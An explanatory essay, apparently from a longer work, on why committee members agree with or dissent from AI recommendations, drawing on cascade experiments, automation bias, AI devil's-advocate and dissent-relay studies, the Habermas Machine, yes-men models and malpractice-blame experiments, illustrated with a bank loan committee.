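*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. When players would have earned more by following others against their own signal, they earned only 53% of what was possible, barely better than choosing at random. Weizsäcker estimated that the average player abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so.

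In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a smaller bias than Weizsäcker had, using largely overlapping data on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the players' signals from the experiments' outcomes, although the players knew the true figures. Using the true figures, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated that players followed others 60% of the time when they should have, instead of the 44% Weizsäcker reported. They also earned 87% of what was possible. When players should have trusted their own signal, they did so 92% of the time. Both analyses show that people follow others too rarely, but the estimates of how much this reduces their earnings differ.

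The two estimates lead to different predictions in the AI example, where a member with a contrary signal faces 2-to-1 odds, or about a 67% chance, that their signal is wrong. By Weizsäcker's estimate, the average person is about as likely to stick with their own signal as to follow the AI. By the later estimate, the average person would follow the AI once that chance reached about 61%, so at 67% they would usually follow it.

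Suppose that members treat an AI the way players in these games treat one another, vote at the same moment, and follow the AI 60% of the time when their own signal contradicts it. A committee of five would vote unanimously for the recommendation in about 38% of cases, and a committee of fifteen in only 6%. These are rough estimates, because the 60% figure is an average over many different situations. But if a large board with well-informed members almost always backed its AI system unanimously, ordinary persuasion by the AI would be a poor explanation. The members might instead have come to agree through discussion, hidden their doubts, or never formed views of their own.

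### How much weight people give to AI advice

People may respond differently to an AI than to other players guessing about urns. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied professional radiologists judging cases with and without AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and wrongly treated its predictions as independent of their own evidence.

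Two of the same economists found a similar result with a different cause. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the US public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They could search the web, received a bonus for accuracy, and saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 80% likely to be true were in fact true. The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3%.

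Although these averages are similar, whether participants or the AI did better depended heavily on the AI's estimate. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they knew things that its estimate did not reflect. They would have done better by following the AI when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%.

The main reason was that participants trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. According to the August 2026 version of the study, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI's evidence would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged the strength of their own evidence fairly well but neglected the AI's. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust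 outside advice, whereas amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it.

The study describes both groups with a simple formula:

log-odds of the person's answer = b × log-odds of the AI's prediction + c × log-odds of the person's own signal

If the two pieces of evidence are independent, b and c should both be 1. Applying the estimated weights to the loan example shows how a member would react if the AI recommended approval but their own signal pointed to rejection.

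| Weights | b (AI) | c (own signal) | Member's probability that the loan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Estimated for the fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 56% |
| Estimated for the radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 48% |

A member with the fact-checkers' weights would only just follow the AI, while one with the radiologists' weights would narrowly reject its advice. If everyone on the committee used the radiologists' weights and voted at the same time, they would all vote on their own signals. A committee of five would then be right 68.3% of the time, which is worse than if it had followed the AI. A committee of fifteen would be right 78.7% of the time, which is better than if it had followed the AI. Giving the AI too little weight makes each member's own judgement worse but can help a large group, just as a second diner who followed their own signal would have helped everyone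 else in Banerjee's queue.

Participants in these experiments worked alone, so their answers were close to private judgements, without influence from colleagues. The experiments did not measure what people say publicly in a group or what they believe about other members. The results partly support this view, because seeing the AI's assessment did change what people thought. In the second stage of the fact-checking study, accuracy rose from 68.9% without the assessment to 72.3% with it. But the results also count against the idea that members who have looked at a case themselves will readily abandon their own opinion. If experienced professionals underweight AI when they are alone and then agree with it unanimously in a meeting, the difference between the two settings needs explaining.

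### Agreement without checking

Automation bias is another explanation for sincere agreement. Members rely on the AI's recommendation instead of examining the evidence, whereas in a cascade they examine the evidence and judge that the recommendation outweighs it. Automation bias can lead a member to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contains evidence against it.

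*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable automated aid failed to alert participants to an event, they missed it more often than participants who had only the instruments. Many participants with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when accurate instruments showed something else. Participants could make these mistakes just by paying less attention to the instruments, without being afraid to contradict the aid.

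Some of this inattention is sensible. Suppose that catching a bad recommendation is worth 10 units to a committee member, that checking the file catches half of the AI's errors, and that checking takes 1 unit of effort. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worth 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.25, so the member checks. If it is right 95% of the time, checking is worth only 0.25, so the member doesn't. Skipping the check becomes a mistake when the AI is much less accurate on some kinds of files than it is overall. If the same AI is right only 60% of the time on loans to new businesses, checking those files is worth 2, but a member who knows only the overall figure will skip them too.

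Agarwal and colleagues measured this kind of response directly in the fact-checking study. When participants could see the AI's assessment, the share who reported using outside sources fell from 69% to 63%, and the share who clicked on the search link fell from 42% to 37%. Time spent on each statement fell from about 48 seconds to 45. Participants cut back most when the AI's assessment had high confidence. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated the probability at 50%.

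The researchers estimate that the drop in effort lowered the accuracy of participants' own signals by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false. The harm may be greater in other settings. The researchers contrast their results with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment on recruiters, in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40% and a less precise one led to better decisions overall.

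People both ignore good AI advice and rely on it too much. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). A plausible explanation is that people discount the AI when they already have an opinion to defend and depend on it when they do not. But the fact-checking study complicates this explanation. Overconfidence was worst among participants who had not used outside sources, so some people who skip the checking trust their own first impression rather than defer to the AI.

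Inattention is harder for a committee to remedy than a cascade. The chair can still ask members who looked at the file and deferred what they noticed, but members who never looked have no evidence to share. If three members of the committee of five never open the file, the two remaining signals are worth at most 0.81 together. That cannot outweigh the AI's 1.10, so pooling them no longer improves on following the AI. Adding members does not necessarily increase checking either, because each may leave it to someone else.

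### Stronger models and shared mistakes

As AI systems become more accurate, deferring to them is more often the right choice. If the AI in the loan example were right 90% of the time, even five contrary signals would not outweigh it. A committee of fifteen that pooled everything its members knew could raise accuracy only from 90% to 91.3%, compared with an increase from 75% to 83.1% with the weaker AI.

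Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the same statements. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time. The older GPT-4o system used in the experiment, without web access, was right 73.3% of the time. The newer model's true accuracy is probably higher, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, they judged that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

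They then used the participants' earlier behaviour to predict how accurate people would be with each model's assessments. With GPT-4o's, people would be right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the model alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 percentage points below the model alone. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did in 2024. If people have since learned to trust AI more, the prediction understates their accuracy, and a larger share of the agreement on real committees is probably sincere than the experiments suggest.

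The calculations for the loan committee also assume that the AI and the members make mistakes independently. This was a good approximation in the fact-checking study, where participants searched the web and GPT-4o could not. The assumption is less plausible when a committee and an AI system work from the same loan file. If the applicant has falsified the accounts, both may misjudge the loan for the same reason.

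Suppose again that the AI is right 75% of the time and a member 60% of the time, but that, in the extreme case, the member is wrong every time the AI is. Deferring is then even more clearly correct, because the AI is right whenever the two disagree. But their agreement is much weaker evidence that the AI is right. If their errors were independent, a recommendation that the member's own signal supports would be right 82% of the time. Here it is right only 71% of the time, which is less than the AI's overall accuracy, because the two agree on every one of the AI's mistakes.

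A member who assumes independence, as the radiologists did, would therefore be too reassured when the AI reaches the same conclusion. The same applies to agreement among colleagues. If five directors each consult a similar model before the meeting and sincerely believe what they read, their private judgements may contain little more evidence than one.

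## The view that AI makes dissent easier

A junior member who objects to a senior colleague's plan may later be passed over for promotion. An AI system has no career or friendships to protect, so it can raise the same objection without anyone suffering for it. Supporters of this view agree that people hold back because they fear one another's reactions, but they expect AI to reduce that pressure rather than add to it.

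Asch's conformity experiments give some support to the view that AI makes dissent easier. Participants found it easier to resist the majority when someone else dissented, even if that dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. Even a weak AI objection might therefore help a doubter. The board of nine doubters described earlier stayed silent because two members were each waiting for one other person to start. If those two counted an AI objection as a start, they would both speak and the other seven would follow. Otherwise, the board would stay silent.

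Researchers have tried three ways of using AI to make dissent easier. The AI can argue against the group or against another AI's recommendation, present a member's doubt as its own, or draft a group statement from opinions that members write in private.

### Arguing the other side

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option at the group's request. People who do this sometimes worry that their colleagues will like them less for it, which is one reason to give the role to an AI.

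Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested the idea with 350 people in 120 online groups. Each group started with three members, though some lost one. They predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, members first made their own predictions, then saw the recommendation of an AI model called RiskComp and discussed the case by text. Each member then made a final prediction, and the majority decided the group's answer.

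To give RiskComp a blind spot, the researchers had removed Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from its training data. In the cases the groups discussed, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time about such defendants and 62.5% of the time about the others. Twenty-four groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old. This devil's advocate opposed either RiskComp's recommendation or the prediction most members had first made. In some groups it posted three short challenges at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion whenever a member argued for the position it opposed.

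| What the AI opposed | When it took part | Groups | Main difference from groups without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskComp | Throughout | 28 | Accuracy higher by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047) |
| RiskComp | At the start | 28 | Slightly more likely to follow RiskComp when it was right (p = 0.062) |
| The majority | Throughout | 17 | None that was statistically significant |
| The majority | At the start | 23 | None that was statistically significant |

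The accuracy gain is at most 7 percentage points, or about one more correct decision in every 15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269 standard deviations. None of the four versions significantly reduced over-reliance. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants RiskComp had trained on, not those it handled worst. In one group, the AI rightly asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but such challenges did not reliably stop groups from following RiskComp's bad advice about those defendants.

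Members of the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest rating of any condition. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. A committee that judged its AI by how well the meeting seemed to go might therefore switch off the version that helped most.

Having the AI challenge the majority had no clear effect, which is the result most relevant to a lone doubter. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the AI's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that its challenges made members less confident and less willing to talk. Current models can argue much better than GPT-3.5-turbo, so weak arguments may now be less of a problem. But the experiment was a poor test of whether AI relieves social pressure, because the members were strangers represented by avatars and had little reason to fear one another.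 The researchers recorded members' private first predictions and their final ones. They did not ask what members privately thought after the discussion or what they believed about their teammates, so the results cannot show whether anyone was hiding a doubt.

### Does it matter that nobody means it?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that role-played dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment behind this claim. Participants exchanged written arguments about how much compensation to award in a legal case, but the experimenters had scripted everyone else's arguments. Each participant learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. In some groups, another member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The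 arguments were identical in both cases. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed further support for their existing view.

That experiment left participants unsure what the devil's advocate really believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore told some participants that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate privately disagreed, and didn't tell the rest either way. They also measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who held the assigned view. This suggests that people respond differently to an argument when they know someone has been told to make it. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s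 Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

An AI system told to object has the same problem. It objects to good and bad loans alike, so the fact that it objected is no evidence about the loan. Only its arguments can change anyone's mind. The same is true when the director mentioned earlier asks an AI to argue against every deal.

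An AI system that assessed the loan and opposed it without being told to object would be closer to a sincere dissenter. If it had a good record, its objection would be evidence against the loan even before anyone read its reasons. A committee could get this kind of dissent by consulting a second system, preferably one that did not share the first one's mistakes, and reporting its answer whether or not the two disagreed.

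However, Nemeth's experiments measured how much thinking dissent prompted, and some doubters have already thought the question through but have heard no one else disagree. For them, an insincere objection may still be useful if it makes disagreement seem normal.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), researchers at UNIST in South Korea, tested this in groups where one member had a financial reason not to disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* describes their experiment with 48 people in 12 groups, each made up of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won. The junior expected one worth 15,000, plus another 5,000 if the seniors approved of the junior's contribution, though everyone received 20,000 in the end. Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire, and the researchers wrote the briefings so that the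 seniors would favour a safe option and the junior a bold one. During one of the two tasks, an AI system based on GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the juniors' average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 3.92 without the AI to 4.68 with it, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. The seniors were also more satisfied. The juniors' psychological safety (feeling able to disagree without suffering for it) rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only 12 juniors this could easily have been chance. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Asch's subjects may have felt the same way about their partner. One senior found the AI useful at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on.

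These results are encouraging about how juniors feel in meetings, but Lee and colleagues did not report whether juniors defended their preferred option more often or gave it up less easily when the AI was present. Some may have been happier because the AI had voiced the objection and they no longer had to.

### Passing on a member's doubt

A devil's advocate can only guess what a silent member is thinking. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that would let the member tell the devil's advocate, but they did not test the system in that paper.

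A group member sends the AI a private message. The AI stores it until its next turn to post, which comes after about eight messages from the group, then rewrites the point in its own words and posts it as its own opinion. If no unused message is waiting, the AI summarises the majority's position and writes a counterargument. A separate check compares each new post with earlier ones to avoid repetition.

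If an AI regularly raises its own counterarguments, it can relay a member's objection without making it obvious that a person disagrees. An ordinary suggestion box hides who wrote a comment but reveals that someone in the group disagrees. In a group with three seniors and one junior, the seniors would soon work out who.

The content can still give the author away. Suppose that the seniors know about the private channel and that a quarter of the AI's posts come from the junior. One post mentions that the loan applicant's largest customer is in trouble, which the junior happens to have been investigating. If 60% of the junior's messages would mention this, but only 5% of the AI's own posts would, the chance that the junior wrote it is

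(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 80%

Although these figures are invented, they show a real problem with relays. A relay is most useful when a member knows something nobody else does, but that information is also the easiest to trace back to them. A general worry about risk would be safer to send, but the AI could have raised it itself.

The UNIST team later tested the relay in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 people in 24 groups, again with three seniors and one junior in each. Every group completed one task without AI and one with it. The AI posted only its own counterarguments in half the groups, and also relayed the junior's messages in the other half. The researchers told only the juniors about the relay, so the seniors had no reason to look for the author of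 a post, but a company would struggle to keep such a feature secret for long.

| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. Counterarguments alone made them feel less marginalised and more satisfied, and barely changed their psychological safety once the same juniors were compared with and without the AI.

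The 12 groups in the earlier paper seem to be among the 24 in the later one, so the good results for counterarguments are probably not a replication of the 2025 experiment. Both papers report an average psychological safety of 4.08 and a standard deviation of 2.15 for juniors who had the counterarguments, and they quote very similar remarks from participants.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed more characters with the relay but did not send more messages, and the difference in characters was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all conditions, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference.

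The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. Seniors felt free to disregard a machine. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Ignoring a counterargument that the AI had written hurt nobody's feelings, but when seniors ignored a relayed message, the junior watched the group dismiss their point and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. One junior who had hoped the AI would win more recognition for their opinion felt "a little intimidated" when it did not. Others disliked waiting for the AI's next turn or thought it made their ideas sound too formal.

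In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that designers have confused anonymity with authenticity. A member may want to avoid punishment for a view and still want the group to treat it as a person's view. The relay protected members from punishment but kept the group from treating their views as a person's. Labelling the messages as coming from an unnamed member might have worked better, and several participants said they might have paid more attention to messages they thought a human had written. The experiment did not test such labelling, so it is weak evidence against anonymous input in general.

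Disguising a doubt as the AI's own also doesn't correct pluralistic ignorance. If all three doubters on the loan committee used the relay, the committee would read three objections that seemed to come from the AI. Each doubter would still think they were the only one, and the vote could still be 5 to 0. To learn that they were in the majority, the doubters would need to know that the objections came from people.

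Neither UNIST experiment can show how much hidden disagreement the AI brought out. The researchers gave the juniors a reason to prefer the bold option and checked afterwards that most of them did, but they did not compare each junior's private preference with that junior's statements or votes during the discussion. They also did not ask members to estimate what the others privately thought.

### Drafting a statement from private opinions

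Collecting everyone's opinion in private also spares members from objecting in front of their colleagues. Google DeepMind researchers built an AI system that does this and then looks for a statement the whole group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Its users never talk to one another, so it does not manage a live conversation the way an AI facilitator does.

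Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a process that takes about 15 minutes per question, usually with five people:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines these predictions in a simulated election and shows the group the statements that do best.
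3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the system returns the winner to the group.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements in the same way.
5. The participants rank the revised statements and then choose between the first winner and the new one.

More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals, and they did not get a round of critiques. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

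In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever they saw last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some groups received new statements generated without their critiques. Participants ranked statements higher when the machine had used the critiques.

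Participants also moved closer together on the issues themselves. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose after people used the machine, but not after they only read one another's opinions. Participants reported their positions in a survey before and after the process, so this looks more like a change in private judgement than a show of agreement for colleagues.

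The results for minorities are mixed. Support for the majority's position grew during the process, so some of the convergence came from people in the minority changing their minds. However, in a later assessment, the system's developers report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority's views more than their proportional share (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025). Participants also said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

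*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this protection is not guaranteed, because the machine's voting rule is majoritarian. Suppose three members rank the possible statements A, C, B, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2, so it wins, even though two members like it least. Nobody puts C last, so it has a better claim to be common ground. The developers' results show how the machine treated minorities on average, so it may still have overridden some of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that a different voting rule could give minorities more influence.

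They also identify problems that would matter on a real committee. The system may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would give those people less influence without anyone noticing. Participants could exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement in their direction. In large groups, maximizing approval might produce short, bland statements with little content.

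A bland statement can hide disagreement in a small group too. On the loan committee, all five members might sincerely endorse the sentence "We support lending to growing businesses, provided that we understand the risks from their main customers." The two supporters of the loan think the committee understands those risks, and the three doubters think it does not. The statement leaves out the only question the committee had to answer. If the minutes recorded it as the outcome, a reader could easily conclude that the members agreed about the loan.

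Several critics trace this problem to the goal of agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people's part in a discussion to writing and rating opinions on their own. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's related argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic discussion.

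The objection about agreement depends partly on what people ask the system to write. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that a group statement could record where members agree and where they disagree, and then set the agenda for further discussion. For the loan committee, such a statement might read: "Two members would approve the loan. Three would not, because they are worried about the applicant's largest customer." Members would probably approve of this statement less strongly than of the sentence about growing businesses, so a system designed only to win approval would be unlikely to choose it.

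The privacy objection is harder to answer, because privacy is also the method's appeal. Members can be frank because they never have to disagree with anyone face to face. The experiments therefore do not show whether people would repeat their doubts in a meeting, and the participants had no careers or relationships at stake. On a committee, someone would still have to read the statement aloud and call a vote, and the three doubters would have to decide whether to stand by what they had written.

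## The view that incentives decide who speaks

Whether doubters stand by an objection may depend on what happens to people who object. According to this view, members speak when it benefits them and keep quiet when it doesn't, so an AI recommendation matters only if it changes who is blamed, promoted or overruled. Kuran's model already gives each speaker a reputation to protect, but here bosses, courts and voters determine much of the risk of speaking, and AI can lower that risk as easily as raise it. If the chair dislikes the bank's new AI system, ambitious members will find fault with it whatever they privately think.

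### Reporting what the boss believes

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees can have a reason to echo their boss even when the boss wants the truth. The blog post Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model, which works like this:

1. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the chance that a loan will default.
2. An employee can investigate, and produces a better estimate by working harder.
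3. The boss wants to reward hard work, but nobody will ever learn the true number. The boss has only a rough estimate of their own to compare the employee's with.
4. The boss therefore pays more the closer the two estimates are.
5. The employee can now earn more by finding out what the boss thinks and reporting that.

Suppose an analyst concludes that the chance of default is 10%. If the analyst doesn't know what the boss thinks, 10% is also the best guess of the boss's estimate, so the analyst has an incentive to report it honestly. But if the analyst hears that the boss thinks 4%, the incentive is to report something close to 4%.

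A boss who wants honest work should hide their opinion for as long as possible, as Overcoming Bias points out. An AI recommendation in the board papers can reveal the chair's opinion early, because members who know that the chair trusts the system can guess what the chair thinks. The same members would contradict the system if they knew that the chair distrusted it. If members' agreement with the AI changed with the chair's attitude while the AI's accuracy stayed the same, that would be a sign of yes-men, although some members might reasonably take the chair's trust as evidence that the system works.

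Many real bosses make their opinions obvious anyway. Overcoming Bias suggests they do this because their own bosses will think less of managers whose staff disagree with them. An executive who persuaded the bank to buy an AI system might want staff to agree with it openly for the same reason.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up some incentive pay to keep employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the right contract can secure both effort and honesty. Their result weakens the claim that yes-men are unavoidable, but it helps committees less, because reappointment and a chair's goodwill rarely follow a formula.

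### Looking competent together

Members of expert committees also want outsiders to think well of them. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, model two members who must decide whether to approve a project. A competent member always judges it correctly, while an incompetent member's judgment is no better than chance, and neither knows whether they are competent. Two competent members never disagree, so a disagreement shows that at least one member is incompetent.

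If half of all such experts are competent, an outsider who learns that the two agreed should give each a 60% chance of being competent. If they disagreed, that chance is 33%. Even the member who was right gains by hiding the disagreement, because outsiders in the model never find out how the project turned out. Both members therefore present a united front. Visser and Swank quote a former governor of the US Federal Reserve: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." They also cite a count showing that only 8% of votes on the Fed's policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

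Concern for reputation can change the decision as well as its presentation. Suppose the committee should approve a project only if both members judge it good. Approval then shows that they agreed, which puts each member's chance of being competent at 60%. Rejection might mean that they disagreed, so it puts that chance at 45%. Members who care enough about how they look will sometimes approve a project that only one of them judged good.

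Members put up this front for outsiders. When they care equally about their reputations, they tell each other the truth in the meeting and show unity afterwards, so the minutes can record unanimous agreement even after a frank argument. Someone who compared the minutes with a private poll might wrongly conclude that members had hidden their doubts from one another. When some members care more about reputation than others, those who care most mislead their colleagues by exaggerating the project's merits. Visser and Swank compare them to the CIA officials who oversold the Bay of Pigs invasion to President Kennedy's advisers. On the bank's committee, the person most likely to do this is whoever championed the AI system.

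Visser and Swank's model does not include an AI, but the same reasoning extends to one. Suppose an AI system's mistakes are unrelated to a member's, and outsiders know the system is right 75% of the time. If they see the member contradict it, the chance that the member is competent falls from 50% to 33%. If the system is right 90% of the time, that chance falls to 17%. A more accurate AI therefore makes objectors look less competent, unless events later prove them right.

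In a laboratory test reported in *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets*, Renes and Visser found that committees with reputations at stake gave observers much less useful information. The most common pattern of statements revealed nothing about ability. The observers noticed and gave less weight to what the committees said and decided, so a united front may impress people less than its members hope. Requiring committees to publish transcripts may not help either, since Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that experts would then hold private pre-meetings.

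### How unequal blame silences a doubter

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan, and a committee member thinks there is a 60% chance that the recommendation is wrong. If the member argues for the loan and the AI was right, the borrower defaults and the member takes 6 units of blame for overriding the system. If the member goes along and the AI was wrong, the bank has turned away a good customer, and the member takes 2 units. The expected blame is

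objecting: 0.4 × 6 = 2.4

following: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The member keeps quiet, despite thinking that the AI is probably mistaken. If both mistakes had cost 2 units, objecting would have carried an expected blame of only 0.8, and the member would have spoken. In general, let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, A the penalty for overriding it wrongly and B the penalty for following it wrongly. Blame favours objecting only when

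p > A / (A + B)

With these penalties, the member would have to be more than 75% sure that the AI was wrong before speaking up. The member has not misjudged anyone's opinion and does not believe the AI, so neither pluralistic ignorance nor persuasion explains the silence.

Most members also care about making the right decision. Suppose the right decision is worth 10 units to a member. Someone deciding alone would add all 10 to the loss from each mistake. On a committee where one vote has a 10% chance of changing the result, the member would add only 1.

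| What the member takes into account | Objects if the chance that the AI is wrong is above |
|---|---|
| Equal blame for both mistakes | 50% |
| Unequal blame (6 and 2) | 75% |
| Unequal blame and the outcome, deciding alone | 57% |
| Unequal blame and the outcome, with a 10% chance of changing the result | 70% |

The member who is 60% sure would therefore override the AI when deciding alone, but endorse it on the committee.

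The pressure to keep quiet also depends on which mistakes come to light, and it is likely to be strongest when the AI recommends caution. When the AI advises refusing a loan, wrongly overriding it leads to a default that everyone sees. If the committee wrongly follows it, the bank loses a customer and nobody learns that the loan would have been repaid. When the AI advises approval, as it did for the loan committee described at the start, wrongly following it leads to the visible default. Fear of blame should then encourage doubters to speak, unless they expect to be excused for following the system.

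### Who takes the blame when something goes wrong

Experiments on medical malpractice provide some of the most direct evidence that these penalties differ. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a hypothetical case against a radiologist. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Bernstein warned that this could leave a radiologist worse off than if they had missed it without AI.

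In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had made the same mistake. Perceived liability also fell when participants learned how often the AI made errors. A bank might therefore make overriding its AI system less risky by printing the system's error rate beside each recommendation, although these experiments did not involve banks.

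In a 2026 follow-up by the same team, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read it twice, even though the diagnosis was equally wrong. AJMC (2026) notes that a second reading might not offer the same protection when the AI misses the abnormality. If evidence of checking reduces blame, professionals have a reason to check more, but also to create records that make it look as if they checked.

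A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI also gave a wrong diagnosis, so jurors might have blamed the radiologist only for the diagnosis. Other experiments allow a comparison between doctors who made the same decision but received different AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of a drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or a much larger one. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German adults and physicians. The table groups the results by the dose the doctor gave and shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the decision was, on a scale from 1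 to 7.

| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, followed AI | Standard dose, overrode AI | Nonstandard dose, followed AI | Nonstandard dose, overrode AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and the same harm, doctors always received a better average rating if they had followed the AI. The difference could easily be due to chance in two cases, when German adults judged the nonstandard dose and when German physicians judged the standard dose. Among US adults, the advantage of following the AI shrank from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 in 2023, although Tobia and colleagues had expected it to grow as AI became more common.

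Doctors faced little or no added blame for overriding the AI when they returned to standard care. In the later study, all three groups found it about as reasonable to reject nonstandard advice as to accept it. A committee member may likewise find it safer to object if the bank's written lending policy supports the objection. However, juries see only cases that went wrong, and none of these experiments examined whether doctors stay silent because they expect to be blamed.

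### What judges and pilots do

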